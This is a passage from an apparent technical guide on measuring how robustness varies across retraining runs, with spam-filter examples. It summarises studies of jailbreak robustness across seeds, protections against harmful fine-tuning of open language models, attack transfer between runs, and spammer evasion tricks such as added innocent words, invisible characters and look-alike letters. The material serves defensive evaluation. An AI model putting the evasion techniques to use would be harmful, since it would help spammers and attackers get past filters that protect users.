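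For some behaviours the base matters much more. Sellam and colleagues also trained a system to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely its answers followed stereotypes about occupations. They averaged the results of five training runs from each of 25 bases. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 on a correlation scale, compared with an expected 0.05 if the base made no difference. Repeated training from one base would not have shown most of that variation.

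For a fixed number of fine-tuning runs, the overall average is therefore most precise when each run starts from a different base. Let σ_b be the standard deviation between bases and σ_r the standard deviation between runs from one base. With k bases and m runs from each, the standard error of the overall average is √(σ_b²/k + σ_r²/(km)). Suppose both standard deviations are 6 percentage points and the team can do 20 runs. If all the runs share a base, the standard error is 6.1 points, and more runs from that base could never bring it below 6. It falls to 3.0 points with four runs from each of five bases, and to 1.9 points with 20 different bases.

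None of these tests involved an attacker. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of repeated pretraining did not include a model trained to refuse harmful requests. But it cites evidence that a model's overall harmfulness can shift with the seed of later fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless.

### Similar accuracy, different robustness

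Le and Cao's ten digit recognisers show the same pattern for robustness to small changes in an image. The share of images provably safe from such changes had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across models, about 500 times the 0.057 points for accuracy. The best and worst models were 83 points apart in provable robustness. On a second task, recognising frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for provable robustness.

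Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers that report better provable robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The comparison is a good reason to ask for repeated runs, but it doesn't show that the improvements were due to chance, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, and methods designed to produce robust networks may give more consistent results.

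Other researchers have found smaller differences between seeds. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also covers digit recognisers, with five seeds each for ordinary and robust training. It measures how much an attack must change an image to fool the model. This amount varied less between seeds for the same image than between images for the same seed.

The two findings are compatible, because measuring at one fixed size of change magnifies small differences between models. When Le and Cao raised the permitted change from 0.006 to 0.008, the average share of provably safe images fell from 82% to 22%, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 29 points therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, or a seventh, in the size of change the models can withstand. A filter's fixed threshold can have the same effect when most attacks in a family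 score close to it.

Sometimes the seed hardly matters to the conclusion. *DACE* (2026) describes a method for training attacking and defending language models against each other, and compares it with a rival method using three seeds for each. The main differences in safety were ten to a hundred times as large as the spread between seeds, so three runs were enough. The paper treats smaller differences in how well the models followed instructions and answered harmless requests as noise.

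### A ranking that changed with more seeds

Anyone who downloads an open language model can train it further to comply with harmful requests. Some developers try to prevent this by modifying the model before release. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared their protection, BECON, with an earlier one, RepNoise. They fine-tuned protected models on harmful examples, asked them 699 malicious questions, and measured the share of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

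With one seed, RepNoise did much better in two of the attack settings. The researchers then repeated both settings with two more seeds. Lower figures are better:

| Attack setting | Protection | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes through the harmful data | RepNoise | 15.7% | 44.4% | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| | BECON | 27.5% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| Larger training steps | RepNoise | 9.6% | 46.2% | 42.2% | 32.7% |
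| | BECON | 34.3% | 33.1% | 32.9% | 33.4% |

BECON did better with both new seeds in both settings. On average, it is now ahead in the first setting and about level in the second.

The new ranking is also uncertain. With three runs, the 95% interval for RepNoise's average in the first setting is 32% plus or minus 37 points. Nguyen and colleagues also chose these settings because RepNoise had done unusually well in them, and results chosen for being unusual tend to be less extreme when repeated. They did not repeat the settings in which BECON had done better, and some of those results might have changed too. There is better evidence that BECON is more consistent. RepNoise's results ranged over 29 points in one setting and 37 in the other, while BECON's ranged over less than 3 points in each. A developer who can train only once may care more about consistency than about the average.

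### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the claim. Suppose a team decides in advance to call a run bad if it lets through more than half of some attack family. If none of n independent runs is bad, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), by the same reasoning as for zero evasions. To estimate the average evasion rate instead, the team needs the standard deviation between runs, s. The margin of error is t × s/√n, where t is a multiplier that is large when there are few runs:

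| Runs | Upper limit on the share of bad runs, if none was bad | Multiplier t | Margin of error for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 4.30 | 2.5 × s |
| 5 | 45% | 2.78 | 1.2 × s |
| 10 | 26% | 2.26 | 0.7 × s |
| 20 | 14% | 2.09 | 0.5 × s |
| 59 | 5% | 2.00 | 0.3 × s |

Five good runs are weak evidence that a training recipe is reliable. If each run has a 20% chance of being bad, a team that trains five times has a 33% chance of seeing no bad runs.

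Five runs can be enough for an average when the results are close together. In the invented table, the filter let through between 8% and 11% of misspelled messages, with an average of 9.4% and a margin of 1.4 points. The padding runs form two separate groups, and the same formula gives 37% with a margin of 38 points, an interval that extends below zero. In that case the team should list the five results instead of an average.

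In the object-recognition study, eight runs gave an average accuracy of 0.573 and another 80 gave 0.580, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both cases. Eight runs were enough to estimate that average, but they could easily have missed a failure that affects one run in twenty.

Comparing two recipes usually takes more runs. A 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% significance level takes about 2 × (3.24 × s/Δ)² runs of each recipe, where s is the standard deviation. That is 21 runs each if Δ equals s, and 84 if Δ is half of s.

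*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a case where researchers did this calculation late. They spent weeks interpreting differences between recipes for training a model to reason in Greek before they trained one recipe with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any difference they had measured between recipes, and five conclusions they had already written down no longer held. Detecting their largest difference, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would have taken about 40. They recommend repeating one recipe before comparing different ones.

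Their three runs also leave the spread very uncertain. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for its true value runs from 2.3 to 27.7. With ten runs, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value. A large spread in one result also doesn't imply a large spread in others. In the same three runs, the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

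### Allowing for runs and test attacks together

An average over several runs has two sources of error, because both the runs and the test attacks are samples. Sellam and colleagues handle them together with a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. For a filter with ten training runs, it works like this:

1. Draw ten runs at random from the ten, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
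2. Draw the test attacks in the same way. If many are rewrites of the same originals, draw whole groups of rewrites.
3. Calculate the average evasion rate of the drawn runs on the drawn attacks.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval.

If each base has several fine-tuning runs, the method draws bases and averages the runs within each. With only a few runs or bases, the interval tends to be too narrow.

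A result can look more certain than it is if the analysis ignores variation between training runs or between test items. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing occupational stereotypes, using 25 runs of each and a test covering 60 occupations. The second method did better on average, but the first did better in 13% of resamples when they resampled both runs and occupations. That figure fell to 0.5% when they resampled only the runs and to 5% when they resampled only the occupations.

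Pairing the runs makes a comparison more precise. In another experiment, the researchers gave each of the 25 bases some extra training and compared each base with its own modified version. Stereotyping varied so much between bases that the ranges before and after the extra training overlapped, but the comparison within pairs showed a clear reduction, from 0.42 to 0.26 on average. A spam team testing a change to fine-tuning can likewise apply the old and new recipes to the same set of bases.

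### Cheaper ways to retrain

The compute needed for a full design grows quickly. Withholding each of six attack families in turn, with ten runs for each, means 60 training runs. That may take only a few hours for small models on tabular data, but repeating the pretraining of a language model takes far longer. Each BERT model that Sellam and colleagues pretrained took about 1,728 hours of specialised-chip time. The fine-tuning experiments on it took only 8 hours of specialised-chip time and about 208 hours on graphics processors, even though they covered ten tasks with five repetitions and a search for good settings.

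Fine-tuning repeatedly from one base model avoids repeated pretraining, and it is enough for a team that will keep using that base. A team that wants to know about other bases may not have to pretrain any, because Sellam and colleagues released all 25 of their BERT models for others to fine-tune. The results apply to BERT models of that size, so a team with a different kind of base would need several pretrained versions of its own.

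Retraining only the final layer takes even less compute, but it misses variation from the rest of the network. If the final layer is a simple linear model, the team has to resample the training data as well as change the seed. Training a smaller model or using a tenth of the data also saves time, but the spread may differ at full scale, so the team needs a few full runs to check.

A team can also give some families more runs than others. For example, it might start with three runs for each of six families, then add seven for any family where the first three differ by more than, say, ten points. If two families do, the total is 32 runs instead of 60. The team should fix the rule in advance, keep the first three runs in the average, and apply the rule to good and bad results alike. Repeating only the disappointing results would make the recipe look better than it is. Three runs will miss some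 rare failures, so this plan is better for estimating averages than for ruling out bad runs.

### Choosing the most robust run

Le and Cao object to releasing whichever of ten models, trained with different seeds, has the lowest evasion rate. They argue that the team would then be tuning the seed on the test results, and that a large gain from a new seed gives little reason to think the model has learned the task any better.

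They also tested whether models that did well on some images did well on others. They divided the 100 test images into two halves, counted the provably safe images in each half for every model, and calculated the correlation between the two counts across the ten models. For the digit recognisers, the correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the permitted size of change. For the Mars models, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83.

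The lowest correlation, 0.31, is less worrying than it looks because it comes from only ten models, which gives it a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79. Each half contained only 50 images, so each model's score had a sampling error of up to 7 points, while the standard deviation between models was only 6. The best Mars model may have been hard to identify because the test was small and the models were similar. The digit models differed enough for 50 images to rank them.

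In either case, the selected result is a biased estimate. Suppose ten spam filters have an average evasion rate of 30%, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 7 points, and half the variance in those rates is sampling error, which is roughly what a correlation of 0.31 between halves implies. On average, the best of the ten will have a measured rate of about 19% but a true rate of about 25%. It is still better than a typical run, but by only about half as much as measured.

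Picking the best of several training runs is reasonable if the team then tests the winner on attacks that played no part in the choice. The new result is a fair estimate of that one model's robustness, whatever the reason for its success. It doesn't measure the robustness of the training recipe, because the next run of the same recipe could be much worse. If the team plans to train ten models every week and keep the best, the selection is part of the recipe. To evaluate that recipe, the team has to repeat the whole process several times and test each winner on fresh attacks.

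The attacks used for selection also need to include every kind that matters. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, models that did well on one stress test were usually not much more likely to do well on a different kind, and the correlation between the spelling and shared-word tests was close to zero. A filter that does best on misspelled words may therefore be no better than average against padding. Ordinary accuracy is also an unreliable guide, since its rank correlation with the results was about 0.4 for the spelling tests and 0.07 for the shared-word test.

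## Telling systematic weaknesses from chance

Testing several retraining runs on the same attacks shows which inputs each run misses as well as how many. Training again by the same recipe won't help if every run misses the same inputs, but combining several runs will help if each misses different ones.

### Three patterns with the same average

Suppose a team trains a spam filter 11 times and tests every run on the same 200 attack messages. Of the 2,200 results, 660 are misses, so the average evasion rate is 30%. The misses could form any of three patterns:

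- Shared misses: the same 60 messages escape every run.
- Scattered misses: each run has a 30% chance of missing any message, so every run misses about 60, but different ones.
- Uneven runs: seven runs miss 12 messages each and four miss 144 each, with chance deciding which.

Real results usually reflect both systematic weaknesses and chance. In the last row of the table, 40 messages escape every run, and each run has a 12.5% chance of missing each of the other 160. The average miss rate is again 30%.

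| Pattern | Messages that all 11 runs miss | Messages that all 11 runs catch | Standard deviation between runs | Evasion rate of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misses | 60 | 140 | 0 | 30% |
| Scattered misses | 0.0004 | 4 | 3.2 points | 7.8% |
| Uneven runs | almost 0 | 0.8 | 33 points | 1.9% |
| Mixture of shared and scattered | 40 | 37 | 2.1 points | 20% |

If misses are independent, the chance that all 11 runs miss a given message is 0.3^11, or about 1.8 in a million. Across 200 messages, the expected number missed by every run is about 0.0004. Even one such message is therefore strong evidence that the misses are not due to chance alone.

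In a majority vote, a message gets through only if at least six of the 11 runs miss it. If misses are scattered independently across runs, the chance of that is 7.8%, so voting removes about three quarters of the evasions. Voting removes none of them if all 11 runs miss the same messages.

Researchers use the same comparison for models built by different teams. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that, in all its datasets, every model was right or every model was wrong on more inputs than independent errors would produce. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed the same 11. On average, two systems had the same result on 74.4% of cases, compared with an expected 66.8% if their failures were independent. The paper attributes the overlap to the difficulty of the cases.

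Two runs are enough for a first check of whether errors are systematic. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, gives each agent two versions of every question. It divides the chance of an error on the second version after an error on the first by the chance of an error on the second after a correct answer on the first. This risk ratio is 1 if the errors are independent. It ranged from 3.0 to 10.7, so most errors were consistent rather than random. A spam team can calculate the same ratio from two training runs. In the mixture above, the second run misses 71% of the messages that the first run missed and 12.5% of those it caught, which gives a ratio of 5.7.

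### Arbitrariness and pairwise disagreement

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) uses two measures of how much retrained models differ. Arbitrariness is the share of inputs on which at least two of the models disagree. Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of models that disagree about an input, averaged over all inputs. If k of M models miss an input, the share of pairs that disagree about it is 2k(M − k) ÷ (M(M − 1)). For example, if four of the 11 models miss a message, 51% of the pairs disagree about it.

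| Pattern | Arbitrariness | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared misses | 0% | 0% |
| Scattered misses | 98% | 42% |
| Uneven runs | 99.6% | 44% |
| Mixture of shared and scattered | 62% | 17.5% |

Arbitrariness rises with the number of runs, because each new run is another chance for a disagreement. With scattered misses, it would be 42% after two runs, 63% after three and 98% after eleven, while the expected pairwise disagreement stays at 42%. Anyone who reports arbitrariness should therefore give the number of runs.

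Low values don't imply a good filter. With shared misses, both measures are zero even though 30% of the attacks get through. The measures also barely distinguish scattered misses from uneven runs, although the two patterns need different remedies. To tell them apart, a team has to look at the evasion rates of the individual runs.

Gomez and colleagues leave out retrained models whose ordinary error is clearly higher than a reference model's, so they measure disagreement among models that a company could just as well have released. A spam team can do the same, but it shouldn't leave out runs because of their evasion rates, since that would hide how much the runs differ.

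### Real differences between runs

Runs of equal quality will still have slightly different evasion rates on a finite test. Jordan gives a formula for how much variation to expect. Let ε_i be the share of runs that miss input i. If a run's misses are independent of each other, the variance of the evasion rate on n inputs is:

(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + ε_n(1 − ε_n)]

For a given average escape rate, the variance expected by chance is largest when every input is equally hard. With 200 inputs and an average escape rate of 30%, the maximum variance is 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. The variance is lower if some inputs always escape and others never do.

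Suppose the 11 evasion rates have a standard deviation of 12 points. Variances add, so the team subtracts the chance variance from the observed variance, which leaves 144 − 10.5 = 133.5. The square root, about 11.6 points, estimates the standard deviation of the runs' true evasion rates. (Jordan also multiplies the difference in variances by n/(n − 1), which makes little difference with 200 inputs.) With only 11 runs, the 95% interval for the observed standard deviation is wide, from about 8 to 21 points. But if the runs all had the same true evasion rate, the observed standard deviation would exceed 4.4 points only about one time in twenty, so at least some of the spread reflects real differences between runs.

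Jordan tested the formula by training image classifiers 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After four passes through the data, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the observed figure was 0.56, which implies real differences of about 0.52 points. After 64 passes, the formula predicted 0.145 and the observed figure was 0.149, leaving only 0.033 points of real difference. Errors on individual images were also close to independent. Among the fully trained networks, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If those results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did.

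Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but real differences between runs accounted for a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real.

The limit of 3.2 points for the spam filter applies only if a run's misses are independent. If the 200 messages are 20 rewrites each of ten originals, with a within-cluster correlation of 0.5, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of 10.5 points. An observed standard deviation of 12 points would then leave only about 5.8 points of real difference.

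### Splitting the variation by family, input and run

The same subtraction can separate all the sources of variation in the results. If each miss counts as 1 and each catch as 0, an average miss rate of 30% gives a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Some of this variance comes from differences between inputs, some from differences between runs, and the rest from particular runs missing particular inputs.

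| Pattern | Share from inputs | Share from runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Scattered misses | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Uneven runs | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| Mixture of shared and scattered | 58% | 0% | 42% |

A team has to estimate these true shares from averages that include chance variation. With scattered misses, every message has the same 30% chance of escaping, but the messages' miss rates over 11 runs would still have a standard deviation of about 14 points. To correct for this, the team divides the remaining variance by the number of runs and subtracts the result from the variance of the messages' averages. For the runs' averages, it divides by the number of messages instead. Standard software for two-way analysis of variance makes both corrections automatically.

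Attack families need to be part of the split, because averages across runs can hide a complete failure. Suppose the 200 messages come from four families of 50, and each run misses one entire family plus ten other messages. Every run has an evasion rate of 30% and different runs miss different messages, so the misses look scattered. But a spammer who finds the family that the filter in use misses can get every message through. Calculating each run's evasion rate separately for each family reveals the failure.

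### Resampling inputs and runs

The pattern also determines how precisely a team knows the 30% average. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap, described in the previous section, resamples both runs and inputs. Its published code takes a table with one row per input and one column per run.

With shared misses, every run has the same evasion rate, so resampling only the runs gives a margin of error of zero, while resampling the messages gives about 6 points. With uneven runs, resampling only the messages gives a margin of 1.4 points, but resampling the runs as well gives about 19. Because the bootstrap understates the margin when there are few runs, the usual multiplier for 11 runs would widen it to 22. The recipe's average evasion rate could then be from 8% to 52%.

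When the team compares two recipes, it should use the same draw of messages for both, and the same draw of bases if the runs are paired by base. If the runs have no natural pairs, it should draw the runs separately for each recipe.

### Replaying attacks or re-optimising them

When an attacker tunes each attack to a particular model, the team can test several runs in two ways. It can tune the attacks on one run and replay them unchanged on the others, which shows whether a particular altered message exploits a weakness that the runs share. Or it can re-optimise the attacks for each run, which shows how many messages an adaptive attacker could get past each one.

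The two methods can give completely different results. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) built attacks on one image classifier and replayed them on copies that differed only in their seed. It used only images that both the original and the copy classified correctly, and all the attacks fooled the original on nearly every one of them. The table gives results for one common type of network, with the size of the change measured across all pixels combined.

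| Attack | Average size of change | Share that also fooled a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the full change allowed (PGD) | 1.41 | 90% |
| Seeks the smallest change (DeepFool) | 0.41 | 5.5% |
| Seeks the smallest change (Carlini–Wagner) | 0.18 | 3.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, required to fool the network by a wide margin | 0.99 | 83% |

The smallest changes that fool a network barely push an image across its decision boundary, the dividing line between two classes. That boundary lies in a slightly different place in each retrained copy, so these changes may not fool the copies, while larger ones usually do. A team that replayed only the smallest changes would therefore conclude that the copies were robust, although the same attack beats nearly any copy when tuned to it. Transfer also depends on the type of network. In another type, only 59% of the PGD attacks fooled a copy.

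In a replay test, the run used to build the attacks will look the weakest because the attacks were tuned to beat it. To correct for this, the team can build them on an extra run that it leaves out of the results, or use each run in turn as the source. If the team re-optimises the attack for each run, it should allow the same number of tries every time. It should also repeat the attack on one run with new random choices, to see how much of the difference between runs could come from luck in the search.

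Suppose rewrites of the same 60 messages evade the classifiers from all 11 runs when optimised separately against each one, but a rewrite that evades one classifier rarely evades another. The training recipe then has a systematic weakness to rewriting, even though no single rewritten message reveals it across runs. Retraining every week would make most of a spammer's old rewrites useless, but the spammer could still create new ones.

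### Why attacks transfer between runs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes transfer to independently trained networks learning the same brittle features. These are patterns that help classify ordinary data but that an attacker can easily change. For a spam filter, one might be the standard confidentiality notice at the bottom of business emails. Most messages that contain the notice are legitimate, so every training run may produce a filter that treats it as evidence of legitimate mail, and any spammer can paste it in.

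Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in four steps:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and change it slightly so that a trained network classifies it as something else, say a cat.
2. Label the altered picture "cat", although to a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Do this for the whole training set, choosing the wrong labels at random, and train a new network on the result.
4. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

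The new network got 63.3% of the ordinary pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns also found in real pictures of cats. The researchers also trained five types of network on a version of this data. The original network's attacks most often fooled the types that learned most from that data, as one would expect if shared features cause transfer.

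This doesn't explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite attacks by Preetum Nakkiran that don't use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments. Training on ordinary attacks gave 62.0% accuracy, while training on attacks designed not to transfer gave 11.3%, barely better than guessing. The attacks designed not to transfer therefore contained almost nothing useful about the classes.

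Crawford and colleagues use retraining to separate the two kinds of attack. They train four more copies of the attacked network with new seeds and average the copies' outputs. An attack's score is how much it changes this average, relative to the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack works on features the copies share, while a score near 0 means it exploits a quirk of the attacked network. The table counts successful attacks with a score below 0.1 as specific to one run. Attack size is the largest change to any pixel, in steps on a scale of 255.

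| Attack size | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks specific to one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The same network therefore appears to have mostly run-specific weaknesses under small attacks and almost entirely shared ones under large attacks. A team should repeat its analysis at several attack sizes before deciding which kind of weakness the network has. The score also assumes that retrained copies behave similarly. Crawford and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when performance varies a lot between runs, which makes the score a poor choice in those cases.

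Attacks may also transfer for reasons unrelated to useful features. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs and measured the angle between the changes that would best fool each one. Before training, the angle was about 90 degrees, so the two directions were unrelated. After one training step it was below 40 degrees, although both networks still did no better than chance and had trained on different pictures. BenShmuel attributes this to similar first updates of the networks' weights. The experiment doesn't show how much of the transfer between fully trained networks has the same cause. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several other explanations, including similar decision boundaries.

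All of this evidence comes from images. It suggests that recurring misses in a spam or fraud filter may come from brittle patterns in the training data, but a team has to check that on its own filter.

### What a recurring miss doesn't prove

If a spam filter misses the same 60 messages after every retraining, the misses have a common cause, but that cause could be the training data, the features, the pretrained base or the test itself. For example, if a harmless newsletter is mislabelled as spam, every good filter will let it through, and it will look like a systematic weakness. The same happens with attacks too garbled to work.

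*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a study of how 12 language models fail at reasoning. One type of failure was the most common in every model, mostly because of the program that sorted the failures into types, but the result had looked like a strong finding about the models.

The team should therefore read the recurring misses before trying to fix them. It also needs to check the messages that the filter caught, or the corrected evasion rate will be too low. Suppose 20 of the 60 missed messages and 10 of the 140 caught ones are invalid. The evasion rate is then 40 out of 170, or 23.5%. Removing only the invalid misses would give 40 out of 180, or 22.2%.

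To find the cause of the valid misses, the team can change one shared ingredient at a time and train several new runs. If the new runs still miss the 40 messages after a switch to another pretrained base, the old base wasn't the only cause. The team can also add similar messages to the training data, though these must not be copies of the test messages. If the new runs then catch nearly all of the 40, a gap in the data is the likely explanation.

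Searching through many inputs also produces false finds. If misses are scattered at random and each message has a 30% chance of escaping in any run, the chance that at least seven of the 11 runs miss a given message is 2.2%. Among 200 messages, about four will reach that threshold by chance, and an engineer could easily invent a reason why those four are hard. Requiring nine misses reduces the expected number of false finds to about 0.1, but it overlooks weaknesses that affect only some runs. The team can instead keep the threshold at seven and test the messages that reach it on 11 new runs. A message with a 30% chance of escaping has only a 2.2% chance of reaching the threshold again. Even 11 misses out of 11 don't prove that a message always escapes, since the 95% lower confidence limit on its miss rate is 76%.

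Comparing many runs or bases can also turn up differences that are due to chance. To check their result on pronouns and stereotypes, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 systems from each of five bases. One base appeared to produce more stereotyped answers than the others, and comparing it with one other base gave a p-value of 0.009. Five bases allow ten pairwise comparisons, so the simplest correction multiplies the p-value by ten, to 0.09. The difference may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker after this correction.

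### Matching the remedy to the pattern

Shared misses require a change to something all the runs have in common. For spam that hides its text in an image, that could mean adding examples to the training data or adding a step that reads text in images. The team then has to train several runs of the new recipe and test them on new attacks from the same family and on legitimate mail. It should compare the results with those from several runs of the old recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calls such repeats the control condition, because they show how much results vary when the recipe stays the same.

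If the misses are scattered, the team can combine runs. One of Jordan's experiments shows why the pattern of misses matters more than the average accuracy. Jordan weakened an image classifier by either removing 80% of its training data or training it without random alterations to the pictures. Either change lowered the average accuracy to 87.5%. Combining many networks raised accuracy to 89.8% with the smaller dataset and to 91.2% with the unaltered pictures. The networks trained on unaltered pictures had 3.5 times as much variance between runs, so more of their errors probably cancelled out.

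Voting affects false positives too. If each run wrongly flags a different 1% of legitimate mail, the majority will almost never flag a legitimate message. The team can then lower the runs' thresholds to catch more spam, until the vote's false-positive rate reaches 1%. Running 11 filters takes about 11 times as much computing as running one.

The fall from 30% to 7.8% applies only to attacks that aren't tuned against the vote. Ravikumar and colleagues developed an attack that follows the average gradient of a group of networks. They found that groups are harder to fool when attacks transfer poorly between members, which they achieved by mixing different types of network and reducing the precision of some networks' inputs. Classifiers that have all trained on attacked inputs may offer less protection as a group, because *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found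 that attacks transfer more readily among them, even when their designs differ.

Changing the training method can also reduce run-specific misses. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, it raised robust accuracy against the smallest attacks from 66.5% to 79.1% and more than halved the share of successful attacks that were specific to one run. But an attacker could still manipulate the features that the runs shared with changes no larger than before. At attack size 3, robust accuracy was only 7.5%. Training on attacked images raised that figure to 83.2% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.1% to 87.8%.

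Uneven runs are a reason to screen filters or make training more stable. In the spam example, four of the 11 runs were bad. If that is the true share, a team that trains three filters has about a 5% chance that all three are bad. If at least one is good, the team can identify it with a modest set of attacks, since a filter that misses 6% is easy to tell from one that misses 72%. But the true share is uncertain after only 11 runs, with a Wilson interval from 15% to 65%. At 65%, all three filters would be bad 27% of the time. Voting isn't a safe alternative, because it depends on most runs being good. If seven of the 11 were bad, the average evasion rate would be 48%, and a vote would lower it only to 45%.

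Before choosing among runs, the team should check that they really differ. For the smaller BERT model, the 15% of runs that did best on one set of examples were only 0.09 points better than average on another, so choosing the best run helped very little. For the larger model, Jordan's results support training several times and keeping the best run. Jordan cites work suggesting that longer training with smaller steps makes fine-tuning the larger model more stable. For the image classifiers, doubling the step size from its best value increased the real variance between runs about fivefold, even though the standard deviation of the test scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

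## Spam filtering

Spammers can tolerate a high failure rate because sending another message costs almost nothing. Anyone with an account at the target provider can also send that account test messages and see which ones reach the inbox. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimate that sending 100,000 test messages is worthwhile if it gets 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A large provider should therefore assume that spammers will test its filter extensively.

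Losing a legitimate message usually does more harm than letting one spam message through, so providers can't simply flag everything suspicious. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blocked one-time password, which can lock someone out of an account. The paper also calculates how the share of flagged messages that are legitimate rises when spam is rare. One of its filters caught 98.7% of unaltered spam and wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages. With that filter, about one flagged message in 120 is legitimate if half of all messages are spam, but about one in seven is if only 5% are spam.

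Operators also retrain spam filters often, and the delay before retraining can matter more than the initial evasion rate. Suppose a campaign sends a million messages a day, and 60% get through until the filter is retrained on the campaign, but only 2% afterwards. If the operator retrains after one day, 720,000 messages get through in the first week. If a different filter lets only 30% through but isn't retrained that week, 2.1 million get through. After measuring the evasion rate for a withheld family, a spam team should also measure how far that rate falls when the filter is retrained on 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of the family.

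### How spammers disguise messages

Some spammers add words or sentences common in legitimate mail, so that the innocent text outweighs the rest. Others misspell words, put spaces inside them, insert invisible characters, or swap a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one that looks the same. Spammers can also reword a message with synonyms or have a language model write a new one.

Some ways of altering text do not survive delivery. Salman and colleagues sent altered text messages to an Android phone and an iPhone, ten for each trick on each phone and messaging system. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact. A third trick, a control character that reverses the order in which text appears, was not a feasible attack because the sender's messaging app corrupted it.

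### Added words, before and after retraining

Lowd and Meek tested two simple filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both give every word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail, and flag a message if the total weight of its words exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek trained the filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May.

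The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam past each filter:

| How the spammer finds the words | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares public text with spam | None | 112 | 149 |
| Takes the first words that help | 3,000–4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Searches for the words that help most | 62,000–69,000 | 29 | 9 |

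Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but a spammer who could send test messages could fool it much more easily. These results count only spam that the filters had blocked before the attack, so the full evasion rate would be higher. Lowd and Meek set the false-positive rate at 10%, partly because users label some messages wrongly. In a brief test at 5%, the filters were more vulnerable.

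Lowd and Meek then tested retraining. They added words to the spam in 5,000 recent messages, retrained the naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters with extra weight on those messages, and attacked the spam in another 5,000. Before retraining, the attacks had cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much attacked spam as they had originally blocked without an attack.

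However, the words in both sets of messages came from the same lists, so this experiment measured recovery from a known attack. Lowd and Meek also chose the extra weight based on test results, and they call the experiment preliminary. A stricter test would retrain the filters on one word list and attack them with another, or let the spammer send new test messages to the retrained filters. Because both filters are simple linear models, a team would have to resample the mail, not just change the random seed, to see how much the results vary.

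### Six deep-learning filters

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested newer kinds of filter against a wider range of attacks. They used three public mail collections: SpamAssassin with 9,354 messages, Enron Spam with 33,716 and TREC 2007 with 75,419. On 80% of each collection, they trained six neural networks:

- an LSTM, which reads text word by word
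- an LSTM with an attention layer, which gives some words more weight
- a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns
- a dense network, the plainest design
- a transformer trained from scratch
- DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model

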